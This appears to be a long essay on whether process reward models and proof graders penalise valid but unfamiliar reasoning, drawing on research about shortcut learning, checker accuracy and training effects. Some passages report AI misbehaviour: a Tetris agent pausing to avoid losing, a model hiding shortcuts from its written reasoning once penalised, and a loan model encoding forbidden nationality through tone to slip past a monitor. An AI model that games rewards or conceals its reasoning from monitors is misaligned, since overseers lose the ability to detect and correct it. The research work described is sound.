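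In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a comparison much like the first of these. They built one set of images containing only the hidden features and another containing only the robust ones, then trained networks on each set by four methods. On CIFAR-10, the robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, whichever method they used. For the hidden features, that figure fell as low as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful only to networks trained in one way.

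This is good evidence that the hidden features are less widely useful, but it doesn't show that they are unreal, just as a survey of mammals would miss the birds' colours. The same paper also gives little support for preferring features people can see, because those weren't robust under other training methods or stronger attacks.

The cause of adversarial examples is still in dispute. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that they arise partly from how networks store features, even though the features themselves are useful. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. This does little harm when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 100 features each add 0.01 to the target, the total is 1. In small models, Gorton and Lewis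 found that more overlap made attacks easier and that training against attacks reduced the overlap.

### Likeness to human strategies

In vision, the evidence doesn't support preferring a method because it resembles a person's. In 2022 Thomas Fel, Thomas Serre and colleagues compared 84 image classifiers with people, looking at which parts of a picture each relied on and how they used them. The more accurate classifiers were less like people. A reviewer who marked models down for relying on different parts of a picture than people do would have tended to prefer the less accurate ones.

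The researchers then trained networks to rely on the same parts of the picture as people do, and these networks became more accurate and more humanlike. So accuracy doesn't require a strategy unlike people's, even though ordinary training had happened to produce the two together.

In 2023 Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models by how closely their measures of similarity between images matched people's judgments. The most and least humanlike models were better than those in the middle at learning new categories from a few examples, and the most humanlike were also more robust to attacks and changed conditions. Likeness to people may therefore be a better guide to how well a method will transfer than to how accurate it is now. Both findings concern images and may not hold for written reasoning.

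### Four unfamiliar methods

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 70 + 60 is 17 (130 minus 113). After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network answered nearly all of the others correctly.

It does this with trigonometry. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers using

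cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching identity for sines. Finally it gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network uses five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

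People don't add like this, and the method is even stranger than the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59. But it is valid because the identities hold for all numbers. It is also reliable over the whole range it was built for, because the margin leaves room for the network's small errors in computing those identities.

A sound method can also look messy because researchers are analyzing it with the wrong tool. Networks that learn to multiply on such a clock seemed to use all the frequencies at once, so their method looked less intelligible than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used a mathematical transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, a simple pattern appears. On a clock with 7 hours, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5 on that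 clock. Once the network has converted the numbers to exponents, it can multiply them by adding the exponents.

The second case is a group of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt them the way several published papers had. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came mostly from figures in scientific articles, and the 112,120 others came from one American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore also separated infected patients from the rest. The networks relied partly on the lungs, but also on the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right, and on how high the patient's shoulders were in the picture.

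*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the third. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a chip whose cells software can rewire. The circuit had no clock, and its cells respond within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought such a circuit was impossible. A computer program generated 50 random circuits, tested each on the real chip, and bred new ones from the best, with random changes. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit told the two tones apart perfectly.

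The circuit used only 32 cells. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects, which designers of digital circuits normally try to exclude. The circuit worked across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but not reliably outside it, and its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip. The design would be a shortcut in a product made by the million, but cheap and reliable for a single device in a room with a steady temperature.

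The last case is an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Geirhos and colleagues count this as shortcut learning because it isn't what the designers wanted. But the method is completely reliable at what the score rewarded. A paused game would still not be lost if someone changed the speed or the order of the pieces. The goal is wrong, and the remedy is to change the score. Thompson had to do this when his scoring formula favoured useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output. He adjusted two constants so that such circuits would get zero.

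Someone who calls the Tetris trick a shortcut might test the algorithm under new conditions, but it would pass. To find the problem, someone has to compare the score with what they actually want. The other three cases can be tested without any view of how a person would solve the problem.

### Changing the conditions

The simplest test is to try the method on cases from somewhere else. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, in Spain, predictive performance fell by half. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the original X-rays, although the Spanish images of infected and uninfected patients came from the same region.

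The drop could have other causes. The journal figures may have shown unusually clear cases, which would make the Spanish task harder. The researchers therefore repeated the test, counting as positive only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. It also occurred with simpler networks.

The test misses any cue present in both places. If more men than women were infected everywhere, a network that could recognise a man's chest would predict infection better at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still identify a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at hospitals they had not trained on. Some of the remaining half of the performance may therefore have come from shortcuts too. A network with a sound method can also fail at a new hospital if the scanner there doesn't record the information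 the method uses.

The clock network is unusual because it has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could test them all. For most tasks, people can test only the changes they think of.

### Changing the suspected cause

Researchers can also change one part of an input and see whether the answer changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The network's predicted odds of infection rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. A marker can't cause a lung infection, so people can tell that something is wrong without knowing how radiologists read X-rays.

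The same kind of test can also show that a method is not a shortcut. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies they thought the clock network used, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, about 95% of the total, performance improved slightly. This is strong evidence that the network used the method they had identified and no other.

Researchers can also look for suspicious cues before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single cue, such as image sharpness. If a "detective" can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains a shortcut. Detectives for sharpness and contrast could do this in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated.

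These tests require someone to first suspect a particular shortcut, such as shoulder height. DeGrave and colleagues found candidates using heat maps of the pixels that influenced the network most, and a second network that they trained to make uninfected patients' X-rays look infected. The second network darkened or lightened the lungs, but it also added and removed markers.

Causes spread over many parts are harder to catch. When Thompson held the cells of his circuit constant one at a time, some made too little difference for his automatic test to detect. Once he held all of these cells constant, the circuit was clearly worse. A test of single patches could likewise miss the kind of feature Ilyas and colleagues studied, which depends on thousands of pixels.

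Even a clear result from an intervention shows only what a method relies on, and someone still has to judge whether the method will keep working on new cases. That judgment is easy when the method relies on a left–right marker. But if a model relied on a faint lung texture that no radiologist had described, the intervention wouldn't show whether the texture was a new sign of disease or an artifact of the scanner.

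### Searching for failures

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a method fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes all n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a method that passes 3,000 random tests could still fail on up to about 0.1% of cases, which could mean many wrong answers a day for a popular system.

Searching for variations on the inputs a model handles worst finds more failures than random sampling. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for positions that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, evaluates incorrectly. They started from random positions, kept those on which the program did worst, and varied them to find worse ones. This found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A similar search showed that KataGo, a Go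 program, fails to recognize when a ring of stones is surrounded.

The searcher must be able to recognise a failure. In Go, it has found one if it wins the game, but in most difficult tasks nobody knows the right answer, so Fluri and colleagues used the consistency rules described below. The search can also find failures outside the range of cases that matters. Many of the failures they found were in artificial chess positions without pawns, which masters rarely reach. A search that finds no failures may just have been too weak to find them.

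### Comparing related answers

Two answers can contradict each other even when nobody can say which is wrong. Someone who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. In general, the checker needs a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between their true answers. A model f is consistent if

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

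Any violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong.

Chess has several rules of this kind that a beginner can verify. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board around doesn't change who is winning either. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues counted how often its ratings for equivalent positions differed.

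| Change that should make no difference | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

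The failures are rare but can be serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it rated Black's chance at zero because White could force checkmate. Having Leela search eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven.

Language models did much worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now long out of date, sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which a record can't do. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 decide on bail, it sometimes became more willing to release a suspect after they added crimes to the suspect's history.

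Fluri and colleagues go too far when they write that such errors make any forecast by these models "inherently untrustworthy", since Leela makes errors of the same kind and still beats every human player. A contradiction is a reason to doubt the particular answers involved. The rate of contradictions measures how often such doubts arise, but it doesn't show that the method as a whole is worse than the alternatives.

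Passing the test proves even less, because a chess program that rated every position as a draw would be useless but still satisfy all four rules in the table. Fluri and colleagues chose rules that never raise false alarms, accepting that these rules would miss many errors. A COVID-19 detector that read the left–right marker the same way every time would also pass most consistency checks, unless the checks included a rule about markers.

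### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Some systems combine a neural network, which recognises concepts, with fixed logical rules, which draw conclusions from them. The rules guarantee that the reasoning is valid, but the network can misread its input in a way that still leads to the right conclusions. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines such a "reasoning shortcut" as a way of recognising concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

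In their example, a self-driving car must stop if the light is red or there are pedestrians on the road. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop every time it should. But if the network is reused in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians. A reviewer who read only the car's reasoning, "red light, therefore stop", would have found nothing wrong.

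Such shortcuts can be counted in small cases. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, imagine a model that learns to read handwritten digits but sees only pairs of digits with their sums. Suppose the only pairs are 0 and 6, with the sum 6, and 2 and 8, with the sum 10. The model could read the first pair as two 3s and the second as two 5s. If it reads each digit the same way every time, seven readings of the first pair and nine of the second give the right sums. That makes 63 combinations, and more examples of the same pairs won't rule out the 62 that are wrong.

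One remedy that Marconato and colleagues analyse is to train the model on a second task that uses the same concepts. If the model must also give the products, 0 and 16, only four combinations remain, because it could still swap the digits within either pair. Labelling one 0 and one 2 would leave only the correct combination.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that a few labels can greatly improve concept recognition in practice too. Their method compares each new image with a labelled example of each concept while the model is learning the rules. They measured recognition with the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most instances of a concept and is usually right when it reports one. With one labelled example per concept, the score rose from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on one with coloured shapes.

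This brings back the intended solution, since in practice the true concepts are the ones that people label. A car that grouped hazards in a way no language has a word for would count as taking a reasoning shortcut, even if it stopped correctly for all of them. Confusing pedestrians with red lights is dangerous because it fails in the ambulance. Developers could discover that by simulating an ambulance, without labelling anything, but they would have to think of the ambulance first. Labels are an easy precaution when one example per concept is enough.

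## Do checks on reasoning penalise valid but unfamiliar methods?

Simulating an ambulance or swapping the markers on an X-ray takes work, and a process reward model that scores millions of steps does nothing of the kind. It gives each step a score based on patterns in its training data. That raises the worry that process checks hold models to human habits of reasoning. The worry can be set out as an argument with four premises:

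1. Checkers learn what good reasoning looks like from familiar examples.
2. They therefore score unfamiliar steps lower, even when those steps are valid.
3. Training models on the scores, or selecting solutions by them, removes such steps.
4. Some of the best solutions need them.

If all four claims are true, process checks make models worse at some problems. That conclusion depends on the link between unfamiliarity and low scores, which has the least direct evidence.

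### How small errors add up

A check that is nearly always right about single steps can still reject most long solutions. Suppose it falsely rejects 2% of valid steps, independently of one another, and fails any solution in which it rejects a step. A valid solution with 50 steps passes with probability

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

With 10 steps the figure is 82%, and with 100 steps it is 13%.

A check that sometimes rejects valid steps penalises long solutions, even when the method is familiar. If it rejects valid steps slightly more often when the method is unfamiliar, the gap between the methods' pass rates can become large over many steps. For example, if the check falsely rejects 2% of familiar steps and 5% of unfamiliar ones, a valid 50-step solution passes 36% of the time with the familiar method and 8% of the time with the unfamiliar one.

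Real errors probably cluster, because a checker that misreads a method at one step is likely to misread it at the next. In the extreme case, the check rejects every step of one valid solution in 50 and no steps of the other 49. The error rate per step is still 2%, and now 98% of valid solutions pass. But if the rejected solutions are the ones that use an unfamiliar method, the check has eliminated that method, and an average error rate can't reveal this.

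### How familiar routes get into the standard

Part of the bias can come from written rules, such as the one that required PRM800K's annotators to reject steps that took too long to verify. It can also come from how researchers build training examples. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a training method that learns from pairs of steps that could continue the same partial solution, one good and one bad. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as bad examples, on the grounds that they came too early. Nearly nine in ten pairs therefore teach the model to mark a step down for that reason.

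PRISM gives the example of a solution to a quadratic equation that states the root before the simplifications. Suppose the equation is x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and the solver immediately writes "x = 2 or x = 3". This line is valid, because both numbers satisfy the equation and a quadratic has at most two roots. PRISM's training pairs would still rank it below the next textbook step. Discouraging jumps to the answer is a sensible aim, since a model that makes one has often guessed, but these labels treat a guess and a quick, sound solution alike.

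Proof graders work under similar rules. The judges who marked proofs for Dekoninck and colleagues had to reject any proof that cited a theorem they couldn't immediately find online, so a valid proof that relied on an obscure lemma would fail. They also had to reject proofs that left out heavy algebra, even if the proof outlined how to do it. The models' instructions included the restriction on theorems, with a grade of zero for citing results from papers beyond early undergraduate mathematics.

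The rule had a good reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 olympiad geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry, and always where it seemed to be stuck. A judge with limited time can't easily tell an obscure theorem from an irrelevant or invented one, so accepting more obscure theorems would also mean accepting more irrelevant and invented ones.

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) ties marks more closely to known solutions. The system groups similar solutions from an online forum and uses the group closest to the proof it is marking as a reference. It then divides seven points among the reference's main steps. One version awards points for milestones, which are intermediate statements identical or equivalent to the reference's. An unfinished proof that takes another route may reach none of these milestones and earn nothing, however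 far it got.

The system also counts any contradiction with the reference as an error. This is fairly safe, because two correct proofs can't establish contradictory results. But a proof by contradiction begins by assuming something false, and a careless grader could mistake that assumption for an error.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, gave their grader much more permissive instructions. It must treat the reference solution as sufficient but not necessary. It may not deduct points merely because a proof uses different lemmas or a different order, and it must give an unfamiliar step the points for whichever step in the marking scheme does the same job.

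Even so, the official solution affects the marks. A language model wrote each marking scheme from it, and the experts who reviewed the schemes noticed that partial credit was usually tied to the steps of that solution. For one olympiad problem, the competition's own scheme based partial credit on how strong a bound a student had justified, while the model's scheme gave it for completing steps of the official solution.

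### Do valid proofs lose marks?

Ma and colleagues built a grader, ProofGrader, that has OpenAI's o3 give each proof a mark out of 7 five times and takes the median. They compared it with experts on 435 proofs that three language models had written for 145 competition problems. ProofGrader's mark was more than one point below the experts' for 12.2% of the proofs and more than one point above it for 10.8%.

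To find out why, the researchers read 50 proofs where at least two of the five runs differed from the expert's mark by two points or more. In some, the model had tried a wrong approach, abandoned it and then found a valid proof. The experts marked only the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt and gave almost no marks. In other proofs, it deducted marks twice for a single mistake, or deducted them for a mislabelled point or a missing trivial step.

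Some of these are clear false rejections, but the list doesn't include unfamiliar methods. An unusual method may even get too much credit if it looks sophisticated. One cause of ProofGrader's overly high marks was that it tended to accept elaborate techniques without checking that they worked. In one case, Gemini built an argument around a "height function" but never showed that certain paths don't cross, which the proof required.

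Ma and colleagues also came close to testing this directly. They had three models mark the same proofs under both flexible and strict instructions. The strict instructions required the grader to follow the marking scheme and penalise departures from it. The table shows how far each model's average mark was from the experts'.

| Grader | Flexible instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
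| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.63 | +0.32 |
| o4-mini | +0.76 | +0.40 |

Strict grading lowered the average score of each set of proofs by about a third of a point. It made o3 less accurate but made the other two more accurate, because they had been grading too generously. The averages include both valid and invalid proofs, so they don't show how much of the drop came from valid proofs that used a different method and how much came from bad proofs that deserved lower scores.

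When o3 graded with a reference solution and a marking scheme, it scored good proofs, those that experts had marked 5 to 7, about 0.8 points higher on average than it did without them. A few unfamiliar proofs could still have lost marks.

### The opposite fault

Agrawal and colleagues think process reward models are too lenient rather than too strict. They tested how often several checkers accept correct steps and reject wrong ones. The last column is calculated from the first, assuming that errors are independent and that one rejected step fails the whole solution.

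| Checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Sound 10-step solutions that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 62% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 63% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 15% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.2% |

The first two models accept more than two-thirds of wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues trace this partly to the training data, PRM800K, in which 73% of the steps are correct. A model that learns to predict one label at a time from this data will tend to approve steps. PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69% to 47%.

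GenPRM rejects nearly half of the right steps, so it doesn't fit the claim that existing models are consistently lenient. A checker can also be both too lenient and too strict. Qwen-PRM-7B accepts most wrong steps, but it also rejects 4.6% of right ones, and at that rate it would fail more than a third of sound ten-step solutions.

### Valid answers with invalid reasoning

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from Sun, Yeo and colleagues' *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026). They built the VAIR ("Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning") dataset from grade-school and high-school competition problems with correct solutions. They damaged the reasoning but kept the answer, so a grader couldn't succeed just by solving the problem and comparing answers.

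One of the problems that they used to instruct graders concerns a class of 24. Half the students are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are doing homework. The normal solution is 12 + 8 = 20, then 24 − 20 = 4. A solution in the dataset could have any of four flaws:

- Missing premises (258 solutions): the question no longer gives some of the information, but the solution uses it anyway.
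- Shuffled reasoning (259): the steps are in a random order, so the solution might subtract 20 before explaining where the 20 came from.
- Missing reasoning (228): a necessary step is absent.
- Circular reasoning (256): the solution asserts the answer in learned-sounding language instead of deriving it.

Nine reasoning models marked these 1,001 solutions from 0 to 3. They also marked 861 sound solutions and 861 solutions with bad reasoning and wrong answers, and solved the original problems. Sun and colleagues counted a mark as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less than 3.

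They also recruited 195 American adults with at least a secondary education. Each solved three grade-school problems and marked nine solutions using the same marking guide. An appendix reports their tests of process reward models, including the Qwen team's.

| Grader | Sound solutions accepted | Wrong reasoning and answer rejected | Wrong reasoning, right answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models | 90.5–96.6% | 97.4–99.9% | 25.2–83.4% |
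| 195 people | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.3% | 93.8% | 67.8% |

Each model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, so most were far better at solving than at marking. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the weakest marker. GPT-5 rejected 51.6% of the flawed solutions with right answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 rejected 83.4%. People solved 80.8% of their problems, so their marking of these flawed solutions was only about 6 percentage points worse than their solving. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the models also had to mark harder competition problems, on which they did worse.

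The human annotators also rejected 17% of sound solutions, while none of the nine models rejected more than 9.5%. A developer who replaced the models with these annotators would get more false rejections, at least on easy problems.

The process reward models did no better than the reasoning models, although developers train them specifically to judge steps. Their results also cast doubt on using error rates per step to estimate how many sound solutions a checker will accept. GenPRM accepted only 52% of correct steps in Agrawal's test. If its errors were independent, it would accept almost no sound ten-step solutions. Yet every process reward model in Sun's test accepted at least 79% of the sound solutions. Either the errors cluster heavily in some solutions, or a checker's error rate on one collection of problems is a poor guide to its rate on another.

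### A preference for right answers

Sun and colleagues argue that the grading models are lenient towards bad reasoning when the answer is right. They had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the graders' chains of thought, and it agreed with human labels about 74% of the time. Graders often solved the problem themselves and confirmed the answer, then either overlooked the flaw or excused it. When GPT-5.4 marked a shuffled solution, it recalculated every value and called the order "not ideal".

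A model's chain of thought may not show how it reached its verdict, so the researchers also changed the internal activity of four open models. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made copies with 1 added to the correct final answer. When they replaced the model's activity at the correct answer with its activity at the wrong one, between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed to "incorrect".

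The experiment shows that the answer affects the verdict, as it should, but not that the right answer caused the grader to miss the flaw. A wrong answer is a new error, so a grader that had missed the first flaw for some other reason would also change its verdict.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect valid reasoning. They trained it only on solutions whose validity the model had judged correctly. In one model, the probe was right about 89% of new solutions of this kind but fewer than half of the flawed solutions that the model had accepted as valid. They conclude that a valid answer can corrupt the model's representation of the reasoning. But the model's verdict was correct in every training example, so the probe may have learned to predict that verdict instead of detecting validity.

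If graders do prefer right answers, that should often protect unfamiliar methods. A grader that solves the problem itself and compares answers will accept an unfamiliar method as readily as a familiar one. This protection disappears on problems the grader can't solve, where a new method would be most valuable. Mahdavi and colleagues make the related point that a grader may know one way to solve a problem and still be unable to tell how much progress an unfinished proof has made using another.

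### How much must a solution write down?

VAIR has a reference standard too, and part of it is open to dispute. In one of the "missing reasoning" examples, Henry rides 60 miles, stops first after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives 60 − 20 = 40 miles remaining after the first stop, then 25 miles between the stops, without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 called the omission minor and accepted the solution. Sun and colleagues count that acceptance as a failure.

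The conclusion follows from the question and the earlier step, so the reasoning is valid by the definition used here, although some of the working is missing. This counts as a flaw only if someone has decided in advance how much working a solution must show, and many teachers would agree with DeepSeek-R1. The human participants were close to chance on this category. Sun and colleagues say their instructions explained that such solutions were flawed. The instructions mention "logical leaps", but only one of the six worked examples leaves out a step, and it loses its marks for inventing premises, not for the omission.

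The "circular" label can also be disputed. In another problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution contains invented laws, such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also states that 20 is the only number that makes 60 when added to its double, which is true and takes seconds to check. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks on the grounds that the jargon was unnecessary but the mathematics was sufficient. That verdict is defensible, although GPT-6 Astra wrongly credited the solution with an equation it didn't contain.

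These disputes don't explain away the main result. GPT-5 gave full marks to about 484 of the 1,001 flawed solutions. Even if those included all 228 with missing steps, it accepted at least 256 of the other 773, or a third. The missing-step category matters more for the best models. Claude Fable 5 accepted only about 166 flawed solutions, so all of them could have come from that category.

VAIR also can't show how checkers treat unfamiliar methods. Its sound solutions come from standard benchmarks, so the false rejection rates in the table are for familiar reasoning.

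### What selection removes

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections when a checker chooses among many solutions. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, a the share of wrong ones that the checker accepts, and b the share of right ones that it rejects. If it picks at random from those it accepts, then with enough solutions to choose from, the chance that its choice is right approaches

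p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

The theorem covers two special cases. In the first, the checker never rejects a right solution, and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones limits the result. If 20% of solutions are right and the checker accepts 10% of the wrong ones, the chance of choosing a right solution never exceeds 71%, however many there are to choose from. In the second, the checker never accepts a wrong solution, and the chance of choosing a right one approaches 100% as the number of solutions grows. If 20% of solutions are right, even a checker that rejects 90% of those needs only about 228 solutions for a 99% chance that at least one right solution survives.

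They conclude that false rejections just slow the search. That is true only if the checker never accepts a wrong solution, and none of the checkers in their table comes close to that. In the example with a 71% limit, rejecting half of the correct solutions lowers the limit to 56%.

The theorem also treats all correct solutions as interchangeable. If a tenth of them use an unfamiliar method and the checker rejects every one, selection still succeeds, and nobody notices that the method is missing. If the unfamiliar method is the only way to solve the problem, the checker rejects every correct solution, so b is 1 and more attempts don't help.

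Training can change the model itself. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal result is

new probability of a step ∝ old probability × e^(score/τ),

where a larger τ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose two steps are equally valid, but the checker gives the familiar one 0.9 and the unfamiliar one 0.7. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the familiar step by e² ≈ 7.4. Agrawal and colleagues use this formula to warn about wrong steps with inflated scores, but it applies just as well to valid steps with low ones.

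Rare methods can disappear even when nobody checks the steps. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove this for a simplified model of reasoning, in which each step leads to one of several next steps with a certain probability. They call a route "hard to reason" if it includes at least one step that the original model seldom takes. In their example, a model can compare 3.9 with 3.11 by reading the digits from left to right or by calculating, but it can compare 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0 only by calculating.

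The theorem covers four common training methods that reward right answers. With enough training and no penalty for drifting from the original model, these methods push the probability of every valid but rare route towards zero. Suppose the usual route solves 90% of questions of some type, while the rare one solves 30%, including the 10% on which the usual route fails. A model that can't tell which questions are in that 10% gets the most reward by always taking the usual route. It then fails on all of the 10%, including some questions it could solve before training.

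This supports the claim that selection removes unusual reasoning, but the reward in the theorem is an outcome check, so the effect isn't specific to process checks. A developer who gave up process checks to protect rare methods could still lose those methods. Bu and colleagues report a similar bias when reward models choose among solutions. They also prove that leaving out easy questions or penalising drift helps preserve rare methods.

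The theorem uses a simplified model that receives only the type of question, while a real language model takes the question itself as input and can learn when to use which method. Bu and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to large models. Also, "rare" here means rarely used by the model, and mathematicians may know such a method well.

### The price of readable reasoning

Some developers have found that models perform worse when trained to reason in a form that people like. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model in 2025, it added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, because an earlier version had mixed several. The company reported that this slightly reduced performance, but it kept the reward because it made the reasoning easier to read. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions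 to grade-school problems that a much weaker model could check. People also found these solutions easier to check, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get right answers.

Both results show that a preference about form can reduce accuracy, but not that the models lost a method. A model that switches between Chinese and English may be reasoning in an ordinary way, and a model that has to explain its reasoning to a weaker one may just have a harder task. The OpenAI models are also long out of date.

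Penalising a model's written reasoning may not change what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes such a case. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A process check that penalised a valid but unfamiliar method might likewise lead a model to stop writing about the method while still using it.

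### When the best solution is an unfamiliar one

AlphaGo's early corner invasion and the Princeton chip layouts show that some of the best solutions look wrong to experts. But both came from systems that were checked on outcomes and did not explain themselves step by step. Written mathematics problems at the level of school competitions can usually be solved by a familiar method. That may be why Lightman and colleagues' process reward model picked out more right answers than one trained on outcomes, despite the annotators' rules.

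The harm from losing unfamiliar methods therefore depends on the task. It is probably small for school mathematics and could be large for research or engineering, where the familiar methods may already have failed. Some developers may accept the loss deliberately, as in MONA, a training method that rewards a model only for actions whose value an overseer can see in advance.

### The missing experiment

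None of these studies compares valid familiar solutions with valid unfamiliar ones. A direct test would need pairs of solutions to the same problem, similar in length and both known to be valid. Only one solution in each pair would use a method that experts rarely use, and people who hadn't seen the checker's scores would have to decide which one that was. Each solution would also need a copy with an error added, because otherwise a checker that approved everything unfamiliar would look fair.

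The test could be small. If a checker falsely rejects 5% of familiar solutions and 10% of unfamiliar ones, about 220 of each would make the gap twice its standard error. Ma and colleagues could start with proofs they already have. Their experts gave credit for valid alternative approaches, so someone could record which proofs depart from the reference solution and compare how often ProofGrader undermarks those proofs and the ones that follow it.

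Measuring the effect of training would take longer, because researchers would have to train one copy of a model with the process check and another with outcome checks alone, then count how often each uses the unfamiliar methods. They would also need problems that only those methods can solve. The copy trained on outcomes is essential because, according to Bu's theorem, it may lose rare methods too.

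## Who should set the standard

A check that rejects sound but unfamiliar methods may be faulty or may be working as its designers wanted, depending on what they built it to find. They may want to test competence, which is whether the model's reasoning is sound, or intent, which is whether the model is pursuing something it should not. A mathematician can judge whether a model's proof works, but has no special authority over what the model may do to get one.

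### Competence and intent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe invented loan applications that separate competence from intent. An applicant's cash flow predicts the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it every time. A language model had to decide on each loan without considering nationality. It first rewrote the application to leave nationality out, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

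After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made better decisions than anyone could make without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. For the same figures, the rewrite mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application described the teacher as Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when it described the teacher as English. Changing only the nationality on the applications made the model's decisions much worse, which confirmed that it was relying on nationality.

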